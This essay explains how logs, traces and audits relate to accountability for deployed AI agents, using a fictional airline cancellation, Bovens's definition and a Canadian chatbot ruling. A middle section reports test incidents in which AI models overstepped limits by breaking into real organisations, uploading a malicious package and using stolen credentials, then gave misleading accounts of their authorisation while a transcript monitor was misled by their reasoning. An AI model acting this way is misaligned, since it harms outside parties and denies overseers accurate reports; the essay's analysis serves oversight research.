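# Observability and accountability in deployed AI systems

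## What logs record and what accountability requires

Observability is the degree to which someone can work out what a system did, and why, from the data it emits. Accountability means that an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, a person or body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. Both terms are common in discussions of AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system. An agent may take dozens of steps with nobody watching, so the organisations that run agents keep detailed records of those steps.

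Good records make a system observable, but accountability depends on who owes whom an explanation for what the records show. An organisation can log everything and still lack measurement by someone it does not control, a track record graded by fixed rules, and consequences for bad results.

Suppose an airline puts a customer-service agent on its website, and Daniel Reyes asks it to cancel his Friday flight to Berlin. The agent searches the bookings by surname and date, gets two results, picks the first and cancels the ticket of Marta Reyes, a stranger on the same flight. The airline resells her seat within the hour. Marta, who has never used the chat, finds out at the airport. The airline's log records every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give a similar example in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, where a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel, to show that a delegated task can affect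 people other than the person who delegated it.

### What an agent's log holds

A log is a stored, time-ordered record of events in a system. In ordinary software, an entry might be a single time-stamped line noting that someone requested a web page. An agent's log is more detailed. According to the AI company Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, records an event for each prompt, request to the model, text response, finished tool call, and decision to allow or refuse a tool call. The entry for a finished tool call includes its duration, whether it succeeded and, if it failed, a category of error. An identifier attached to each prompt lets a reader find all the events that followed from it.

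By default, Claude Code's logs omit most of the content. An administrator can see that someone submitted a prompt and how long it was, but must turn on logging to see the text, and use a separate setting to see the details of tool calls. Even when the administrator turns on logging of the raw requests and responses, the logs don't include the model's extended thinking, which limits how much anyone can learn about why the agent did something. These defaults are sensible because prompts often contain personal data and company secrets, but an organisation may later have proof that a tool ran and no record of what anyone had asked for.

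Approvals are harder to read than they look. When a user clicks "Yes" at a permission prompt, the entry attributes the decision to the user. When a call goes through without a prompt, the entry usually gives the source as "config". That one word covers a project's settings, the user's own saved rules, a company-wide policy, a permission granted earlier in the session and several other possibilities, and Anthropic notes that the value does not indicate which of them applied. (A separate field does give the verdict of an automatic classifier, where one decided the call.)

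Log entries on their own are also scattered. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to an open toolkit for collecting such data, notes that they usually lack context, such as where a call came from. A trace supplies that context by linking all the steps an AI system took on one task into a tree, in which each unit of work, or span, sits under the span that started it. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a recorded session in which a single turn took 1 minute 37 seconds and included 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The main agent handed parts of the work to two subagents, whose work overlapped. Anyone who opens the trace can select a step and read its recorded input, output, duration and status.

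Metrics throw that detail away and keep totals over a period. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists counters for tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), cost, sessions, lines of code and tool decisions. In the Reyes case the three kinds of record might look like this:

| Record | What it covers | What the airline would see |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | One event | 14:02:11, cancellation tool called, success |
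| Trace | All the steps of one task | Daniel's request, the search, the two results, the choice of Marta's booking, the cancellation, the confirmation message |
| Metric | A total or average over time | 212 cancellations this hour, error rate 0.4% |

The contents of a trace depend on who set it up. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give developers shared field names so that records from different products can be compared. Under these conventions, a trace includes the agent's name, its version and the model where available. Messages and system instructions (the deploying company's standing instructions to the model) are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

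### How monitoring uses the records

Monitoring means checking records or live activity for signs of trouble, and both people and software do it. Typically, software tracks metrics and sends an alert when one crosses a threshold. An engineer then opens the traces behind the alert and searches the log for similar events.

This monitoring would miss the mistake in Marta's cancellation. The tool returned "success", the error rate did not change, and the count of cancellations rose by one, as it would have for the right ticket. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. To catch the mistake, the airline would need a check written for it, such as one that compares the name on the ticket with the name of the customer in the chat. To stop the cancellation, the check would have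 to run on live activity, because OpenAI builds its traces only after a turn ends, when the ticket has already been cancelled.

These practices are not settled. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, ran three workshops with practitioners to identify the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. The resulting 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, catalogues gaps, barriers and open questions.

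The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term observability into control theory around 1960. A system is observable in his sense if an engineer can reconstruct its internal state from measurements of its outputs. For example, an engineer can compute a train's speed on a straight track by recording its position for a few seconds, but a record of its speed alone never reveals where the train is. Software engineers adopted the term in the 2010s, when services had spread across so many machines that nobody could foresee all the ways they might fail. OpenTelemetry accordingly defines observability in terms of asking questions about a system from outside, including questions nobody had planned for.

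The train example applies to agents too. If nobody recorded who gave the airline's agent the authority to cancel Marta's ticket, ten times as many log entries about tool calls will not show it.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

One history of the word "accountability" traces it to bookkeeping in 1085, when William I of England required property holders to provide a count of what they possessed. People now mostly use the word for the reverse, authorities answering to citizens. It has also become very vague. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it.

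Bovens wanted something narrower, a test for whether a given official or agency in the European Union was subject to accountability at all. His definition transfers to the airline without much trouble:

1. There is an actor, either an individual or an organisation. Here it is the airline.
2. There is a specific forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Say it is the regulator that handles passengers' complaints.
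3. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to that forum. The duty can be formal, as with a statute, or informal. Propaganda does not count, and neither does information put out to the public in general.
4. The forum can ask questions, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate. Why did the agent search by surname when every booking has a reference number?
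5. The forum can pass judgement. It may well approve.
6. The actor may face consequences, anything from a fine to the loss of a reputation.

The possibility of consequences is the disputed part. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from handing over information with no commitment. He requires only the possibility, so a regulator that investigates and clears the airline has still held it to account. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes give rewards. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

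The stricter definition seems right for AI agents. Under the looser one, an airline that sent Marta the full transcript and answered her questions would count as accountable even if it kept her money.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a good quality that people ascribe to an organisation, while the mechanism is an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that advertises "accountable AI" may be claiming only the virtue. An outsider can check for the mechanism by asking who the forum is and what it can do.

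People use several other words as if they meant accountability. Transparency is the availability of information, whether or not any forum examines it. The airline could publish its agent's error rate every month even if nobody read it. Responsibility means either having a task or having caused an outcome, so the engineer who wrote the surname search is responsible for it even if no one asks her about it. Liability is legal exposure to a cost. If a court orders a refund, the airline can pay it without explaining anything. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. A researcher might show exactly why the agent preferred Marta's booking without being obliged to explain it to anyone.

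Transparency is easy to mistake for accountability. Cranefield and Oren summarise a review of evidence from human institutions by Jonathan Fox, who concluded that transparency does not necessarily produce accountability, or the reverse. On Fox's account, an institution that must also explain itself on demand has a soft form of accountability, while the hard form requires someone with the capacity to impose sanctions or provide compensation.

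### The parties to a deployment

The developer builds an AI system and the deployer puts it to use. In the Reyes case an AI company built the agent, and the airline connected it to the booking system. Daniel is the user. Marta is an affected person, someone whose interests the agent's action affects whether or not she uses the agent. The regulator, the courts and the airline's own board are all possible forums.

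According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the record to show the detailed sequence of steps and the errors, while auditors need it to show the permissions and the version of the policy in force. An affected person may need only the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have mistakes corrected. By default, most of what an agent's log contains is for the developer.

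When two companies are involved, it may be unclear who the answerable party is, meaning who must give the account and bear the consequences. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account without asking which official did what. This works within the airline but does not help divide responsibility between the airline and the developer.

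Cranefield and Oren argue that software agents could take part in accountability relations, both giving accounts and demanding them. In their fictional earthquake-relief mission, a human operator asks a delivery robot why it was late. The robot cites a rule about when it may request a new map, and the operator changes the rule and sends a drone with the urgent supplies. The robot gives the account, but a person judges it and decides how to fix the problem. An airline's agent could also explain its actions, but it has no money to refund a ticket, which is a good reason to hold only people and organisations answerable.

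### What the airline can and cannot settle from its log

Assume the airline had switched on every kind of recording. Its engineers can then establish within minutes that Daniel asked for one cancellation, that the search returned two bookings, that the agent chose Marta's, that the call succeeded at 14:02 and that the agent told Daniel all was well. An outsider would want some assurance that the record is complete and unaltered, which is part of what people mean by auditability. Grant that as well, and these questions remain:

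- Who authorised the cancellation? Daniel asked about his own ticket. The airline gave the agent credentials that could cancel anybody's. An approval marked "config" would show that some rule or setting let the call through, and leave open who chose it and whether that person meant it to cover a stranger's booking.
- Who must explain it, and to whom? The developer can argue that the airline should have required a booking reference, and the airline can argue that an agent with two results in front of it should have asked. Both have a point. The log is equally consistent with either of them owing Marta an explanation, or with neither.
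- Who decides whether it was wrong? So far the only people who have read the log work for the airline. If its policy allowed searches by surname, they may conclude that the agent worked as intended.
- Who repairs it? Someone else now has the seat, so there is nothing to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo note that a cancelled reservation may call for compensation instead, which takes a person with the power to pay. They also argue that an affected passenger needs an identifier for the action and a way to challenge it, even though she never operated the agent. Marta has no chat history and no case number, and when she rings the airline she may have trouble explaining which event she is complaining about.

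## Why a complete record does not make anyone answerable

Marta's trouble with the airline is one case of a general argument. It has three steps:

1. An actor is accountable only if some forum can question it, judge its conduct and impose consequences. This is Bovens's definition.
2. A record supplies none of these. A log can be complete and accurate while nobody outside has a right to see it, nobody has set a standard for judging what is in it, and nobody who reads it has the power to order a refund.
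3. So an organisation can run a system whose every step it can reconstruct, and answer to no one for what the system does.

A deployed AI system can have a complete record without anyone being answerable for what it does, though how often this happens is an open question. Logs are still valuable, since a court that questions the airline will get further with a trace than without one.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and the definition is easier to dispute. In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Public Management*, Bovens (2005) allowed that a forum could be "virtual", such as God, a person's conscience or, for public managers, the general public. On that reading, an engineer who opens Marta's trace and feels ashamed has already faced a forum, and the log alone may have caused this. But Marta has no way to find out whether the engineer felt anything. The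 narrower definition that Bovens adopted in 2007 requires a specific forum, and an outsider can check whether one exists.

It is harder to argue that a record supplies a forum. If someone leaked the airline's log to a newspaper and a regulator then opened a case, the newspaper and the regulator would be the ones asking questions. The log would have changed nothing if it had stayed on the server. Software that reads live records and blocks a bad cancellation does prevent harm, which may matter more to Marta than any explanation. But it does not settle who answers for a bad cancellation that the software misses.

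A better objection is that recording changes behaviour by itself. If every change to the booking agent carries an engineer's name, the engineer may take more care, even if nobody ever asks about it. This objection has some support. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues on how record-keeping meant to support accountability changes an organisation's work. But those changes include resistance and worries about surveillance, so more records don't reliably mean more care. People also presumably mind being on record because they expect someone to read it and act on it, and we would need evidence to know how much of the effect survives when no penalty ever follows. Even if all of it survives, it improves the odds for later passengers without getting Marta a refund.

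### What public documents on agents describe

The argument would matter little if everyone who built agents also built ways to challenge them. Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of this in 63 public documents about systems that act through tools. They reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each, they asked what a reader could reconstruct about the controls around an agent's actions.

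Shi and DiFranzo arrange these controls along what they call an action path, which follows a single action through seven stages, from permitting it to challenging it. The table applies the stages to Marta's ticket and shows in how many of 63 documents they found the matching function.

| Stage | What it would mean for Marta's ticket | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A rule about whose bookings Daniel's request lets the agent change | 17 | 38 |
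| Action | The tool call that cancelled the ticket | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | Evidence linking Daniel's request to the cancellation | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | A pause before the cancellation that shows the traveller's name | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | A new seat, or compensation | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | A way for Marta to challenge the cancellation and get a review | 1 | 28 |

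Following one action from start to finish catches failures that a list of features would miss. For example, a system may pause before it deletes a file but not before it sends a message, or a validator may inspect the result but have no authority to stop anything.

The coding rules were fairly strict. Asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task counted as reliability, not recovery, because a second attempt does not undo the effects of the first, such as an email already sent. A feedback form with no documented review behind it counted as partial contestability at best. The one clear case of contestability came from a general framework for designing contestable AI, not a description of a working agent.

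Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge several limits. They chose documents that were rich in detail, so the counts are not rates for agents in general. One person did most of the coding, and the study does not estimate how closely a second coder would have agreed. They also had access only to public material, and an airline may well have an appeals desk that no technical document mentions.

The contrast is probably also weaker than 37 to 1 suggests. To enter the sample, a document had to describe at least one mechanism through which a system acts, which goes some way towards guaranteeing high counts at the top of the table. If partial cases counted too, traces would be visible in 60 documents and contestability in 29, still a gap but a much smaller one. And a research paper about a coding agent has little reason to discuss complaints. (The 17 other documents do lean the same way, with clear traces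 in nine, a clear checkpoint in one and clear recovery in none.)

The audit does support the narrower claim that people who write publicly about agents explain what agents do in far more detail than how anyone could challenge it. A real case is more useful than the audit for understanding what an organisation does with its records.

### Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found that, during testing, its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model, so no customer was using the models and they lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products.

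The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A partner firm, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents:

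- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target and found a real company with nearly the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
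- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The records of all this were excellent. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and the saved transcripts held the models' actions along with their written reasoning, which Claude Code's ordinary logs leave out. The Mythos 5 transcript alone covers almost 1,900 actions. Even so, months went by before anyone at Anthropic knew what was in them:

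- **January:** an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's systems during a test.
- **April:** the earliest of the incidents in the July account takes place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **23 July:** Anthropic begins reviewing its own transcripts and stops its cybersecurity tests.
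- **24 July:** reviewers, searching what came to 141,006 runs, have identified three incidents.
- **27 July:** Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations.
- **30 July:** Anthropic publishes its account.
- **August:** staff find the January incident.
- **9 September:** Anthropic publishes a longer assessment, after a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts.

The records were good enough for Anthropic's staff to find, in about a day, incidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring. But staff searched them only after another company's disclosure gave them a reason to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally put only a sample of transcripts through automated review afterwards.

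The victims could not have supplied the reason either. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July account, and neither had detected the intrusion. The press could do little questioning at first. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) took its account of the events from Anthropic's own post, which did not name the affected organisations.

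The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set that included the January incident. Staff noticed the set while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. In the January run, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually got into a stranger's machine, collected passwords and read one person's personal information. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider scan that followed passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look and found no further incident as bad as these.

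### How the July account changed

A complete record can also mislead the people who do read it. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents largely through what the models had written about their situation. The models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning, so the company concluded that they had mostly believed this, arguably with good reason, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

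In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment found two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence in front of them and a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

The change came from experiments on the transcripts. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

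In another experiment, the researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to decide to upload the package, added stronger evidence that the internet was real, and reran the model from there. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had held back only when it thought the target was real, it should have acted outside the environment less often. After an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model did not upload the package by the original route in any rerun.

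The July account had also presented it as reassuring that the research model stopped when it recognised a real target. When researchers reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack.

When researchers questioned the models, they got answers that were not in the transcripts. Opus 4.7 almost never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack the real company. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question. This rose to 27% when the question was framed as a private note that its operators would not read, though Anthropic cautions that the effect is not large. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify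 the answers and could not check all of their work by hand.

One of Anthropic's own monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after a run, flagged far more of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it had less of the record. With the model's reasoning included, it flagged about 1% of them, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

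### Whether an internal team is forum enough

All of this could be taken as a defence of Anthropic. Its own staff found the incidents, told the victims, published an account and then corrected it, even though the correction somewhat damaged the company's image. If internal teams can do that, perhaps a company needs no other forum.

Internal teams can be forums, since an engineer answers to a manager who can question and overrule her. The teams at Anthropic also had real power. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Earlier, in April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was concerned about flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems.

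The company as a whole is then both the actor and the forum, which is a problem. By Anthropic's own account, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An outside reviewer could also make this ordinary mistake.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found much more usable. That version had not practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Leaving those tasks out was a mistake, as Anthropic now says. Releasing it was defensible on what people knew at the time, since the difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs. But the people weighing usability against caution worked for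 the company that would sell the model, while part of the harm from a reckless model falls on outsiders like the security company whose credentials leaked.

Anthropic chose to publish what its internal team found. If another company had found the same thing and kept quiet, outsiders could not have distinguished it from a company that had never checked. An internal team may therefore be an adequate forum for the engineers who work under it, but it is not adequate for the organisations that Claude broke into, which could not convene the team and did not know they had anything to ask.

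### Accountability on thin evidence

Good records of what an AI system did are not enough to hold a company accountable for the system, and the law gives two reasons to doubt that they are even necessary.

One counterexample is strict liability, a rule under which a party must pay for harm it caused even if it took every care. A common example is the keeper of a dangerous animal that escapes and injures someone. If such a rule covered booking agents, Marta would have to show that the airline's agent cancelled her ticket and that she lost money as a result. She would not need the trace, because how the agent chose between two bookings would not affect her claim. Strict liability shows that consequences can follow without any record of how a decision was made, but the counterexample is limited because liability alone does not oblige the airline to explain itself.

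The other is a Canadian case in which a company had to answer for its chatbot at a written hearing. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The policy on a page linked from the same answer did not cover claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

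Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The evidence of what the chatbot had said was a screenshot Moffatt had kept. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, had to rely on a general description of chatbots in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

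Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which is not a strict liability claim because it requires showing, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Rivers found that the airline had failed to take such care, without learning anything about how the chatbot produced its answer. It was enough that the answer was wrong and that the airline could not explain why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another.

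Gaps in the evidence mostly hurt the airline. Its defence based on its tariff, the document setting out its conditions of carriage, failed because it did not produce the relevant part. It also denied Moffatt's claim that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way but offered no other figure. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline would have produced better evidence if it had any. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of $812.02, within 14 days.

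So a forum questioned the company's conduct, judged it and imposed a consequence, based on a screenshot, some emails and the price of two tickets. A forum that has the power to hold missing evidence against the party best placed to provide it can make up for much bad record-keeping.

The *Moffatt* decision carries little legal weight. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools. But a single small case is enough to refute the claim that accountability always needs a good record of the system.

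It was also an easy case because the chatbot's mistake appeared as text on the customer's own screen, the customer saved it, and the airline had admitted the error in writing. Marta has no such evidence. The booking system will show that her ticket is gone, which may be enough to get her money back, but not whether Daniel, the agent or a member of staff was at fault. If the airline says that she cancelled the ticket herself, she will need its log to prove otherwise.

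Thin evidence also limits what a forum can decide. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal had no way to judge whether an update would work, because nobody had shown it why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. It could award a refund without knowing the cause, but a regulator deciding whether the chatbot should stay online would need to know it.

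## What a record must contain to serve as evidence

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge what happened. In Marta's case, a regulator would have to establish what the agent did, whether that broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the airline's log is genuine.

Observability mostly serves the people who run a system. An engineer fixing a bug has little reason to doubt her own log, and she can ask a colleague about anything missing from it. An auditor may have to rule against the company that wrote the log, so she needs it to show who approved an action and on whose behalf, and she needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. A dashboard of prompts and tool names can be enough for the engineer but too little for the auditor to reach a decision.

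*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The paper uses "accountable" to mean that an auditor can determine from the record whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't, which makes the claim close to true by definition. In Bovens's broader sense of accountability the claim is false, as the Air Canada case shows. The paper is more useful for its account of what the record has to contain.

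### The parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor wants to reach and work backwards. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each of the five parts depends on a different dimension of auditability:

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | What the auditor asks about Marta's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | Which ticket did the agent cancel, and on what instruction? |
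| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Did the agent try something else first, or get an approval? |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Did the cancellation break a stated rule? |
| r, the responsible component or chain | Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the cancellation in motion? |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity | Could anyone have changed the log since? |

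Action recoverability has two measures: coverage, which is how many of the relevant actions appear in the record, and fidelity, which is how much of the needed detail about each one the record keeps. Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a cancellation: the ticket, its holder, the customer who asked and the result. A log that lists all 212 of the hour's cancellations but keeps only the ticket and the result scores 100% for coverage and 50% for fidelity.

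Lifecycle coverage is easier to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but leaves out that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that got around the rule.

Nian and colleagues argue that a record needs all five dimensions because any one can fail while the other four hold. They do not formally prove that five are enough. They call an agent's run auditable when its scores pass thresholds set separately for each deployment, but they give no guidance on how high those thresholds should be. An airline could therefore set them at the scores its log already gets.

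### Three rules and a missing field

Policy checkability produces the paper's one formal result, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the airline's log of Daniel's chat holds only this:

| Time | Step | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:58 | Search | Surname Reyes, Friday; two results |
| 14:02:11 | Cancel | Ticket holder Marta Reyes; success |
| 14:02:15 | Message to customer | Confirmation of the cancellation |

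And suppose the airline has these rules for its agent:

1. It must search for a booking before it cancels one.
2. It may cancel a ticket only at the request of the ticket's holder.
3. If a search returns several bookings, it must get the customer's approval of one before cancelling it.

The log is enough for an auditor to decide whether rule 1 was followed, because it shows that the search came 13 seconds before the cancellation. It isn't enough for rule 2, because it includes the ticket holder's name but not that of the customer in the chat, so Marta may have cancelled her own ticket. It also isn't enough for rule 3, because it has no field for approvals. Daniel may never have approved anything, or the airline may not record approvals.

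Adding one field to the record, the name of the customer in the chat, makes rule 2 decidable and shows that the agent broke it. Two of the three rules can then be decided, but rule 3 can't be until the airline starts recording approvals. The new field would also help with any other rule that depends on who is asking, such as who may change a seat or read a passenger's contact details.

In general, each rule π needs a set of fields, F_π. If one of those fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the outcome is "undecidable", written ⊥, because deciding the rule requires every field in F_π and no entry supplies the missing one. Nian and colleagues admit that this "is not a deep result", but it means the airline could log a million cancellations in the original format and be unable to check rule 2 for any of them.

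The airline also has to add the field before something goes wrong, because later analysis cannot recover a detail that left no trace. In Marta's case, the airline might be lucky and find Daniel's name in a separate chat transcript.

The result covers only rules that a machine can check. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer is too vague to qualify. A forum has to judge whether it was careless to pick the first of two results, because no extra field in the record would settle that.

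### Protecting the log from changes

A log with all the right fields is weak evidence if the airline could have rewritten it after Marta complained. Nian and colleagues grade this protection on four levels:

- **Level 0, editable:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1, append-only:** people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone replaced Marta's name in the 14:02:11 entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the copy in the next entry.
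- **Level 3, signed:** the system signs entries or batches of them with a secret key, and an outsider can check the signatures without relying on the airline's own software.

Of the earlier approaches that the paper reviews, only two offered any tamper-evident protection.

The higher levels still have limits. If the airline holds the whole chain, it could change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it, and if it also holds the key, it could sign the new version. An outsider is safer if she received a copy of the latest fingerprint before the change. Signing an old log protects it from later changes but can't show whether anyone changed it earlier. A signature also identifies who signed an entry without proving that the entry is true.

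### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies, one on whether current projects are ready for audits, one on whether better records slow agents down, and one on what an auditor can do when logs are missing.

For the first, they used a tool that inspects code without running it on six prominent open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. They reason that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the quality of any log. Raw counts from this kind of tool can also be misleading. A later version produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, then classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

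The second study is more convincing. It tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against the organisation's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. An airline can't reasonably use delay as a reason to refuse to keep tamper-evident records, although the delay figures don't include the cost of storing the records or paying people to review held calls.

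The recovery study dealt with text that several agents had written together and that had since lost its labels. Its method subtly biased each agent's choice of words in a pattern that someone with the right key could detect, much like a watermark. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens to the correct agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%. That was better than existing methods, which reached at most about 4%, but it would still be little use to Marta in a dispute. The method also can't restore a missing approval or show whether anyone broke a rule.

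The same group built all three tools and has not yet done a complete audit of any deployed system. The case for the five dimensions therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind them.

### Many hands and delegation chains

Aegis recorded which component made each tool call but not the full chain of requests behind it. Bovens's problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, gets worse with agents because some of the contributors are software from different companies. A request may pass from a user to an agent, then to a skill (a package of instructions and code that the agent loads for a task), a tool and an outside service, with a human approval at some point.

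Suppose the airline's chat agent hands cancellations to a second agent, which the airline rents from a reservations company. The chat agent passes on "cancel the Reyes booking for Friday", omitting Daniel's first name. The second agent finds two bookings and picks one. If the log records only the call that cancelled the ticket, the reservations company appears to be at fault. When the chat agent's message is also in the log, the airline's own agent seems at least as much to blame.

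Even a complete chain may not identify who is accountable, because it ends in components. Someone still has to establish which organisation is responsible for each component, and that depends on contracts and law that the log does not contain.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to trace causes through such chains. It is designed for fleets of robots, where a vendor, an operator and an insurer may blame one another after an accident. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, its intended effect, and references to the earlier messages it acts on. The system regularly publishes a fingerprint of all recent messages, so all the parties hold the same fingerprint and none can rewrite the record alone.

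After an accident, Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages, X\*, whose change would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding a set of other messages, W\*, as they were. It replays the events to confirm the result. Each message in the set gets a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

If two robots each give a command that would have been enough to cause an injury, both commands have to change to prevent it. That set of changes has two members, so each robot gets a grade of ½. In Marta's case, removing the cancellation would have saved her ticket, so the agent that issued it gets a grade of 1. If the airline had also assigned a program to compare the names and the program had never done so, the missing check would get a grade of 1 too. The grades don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

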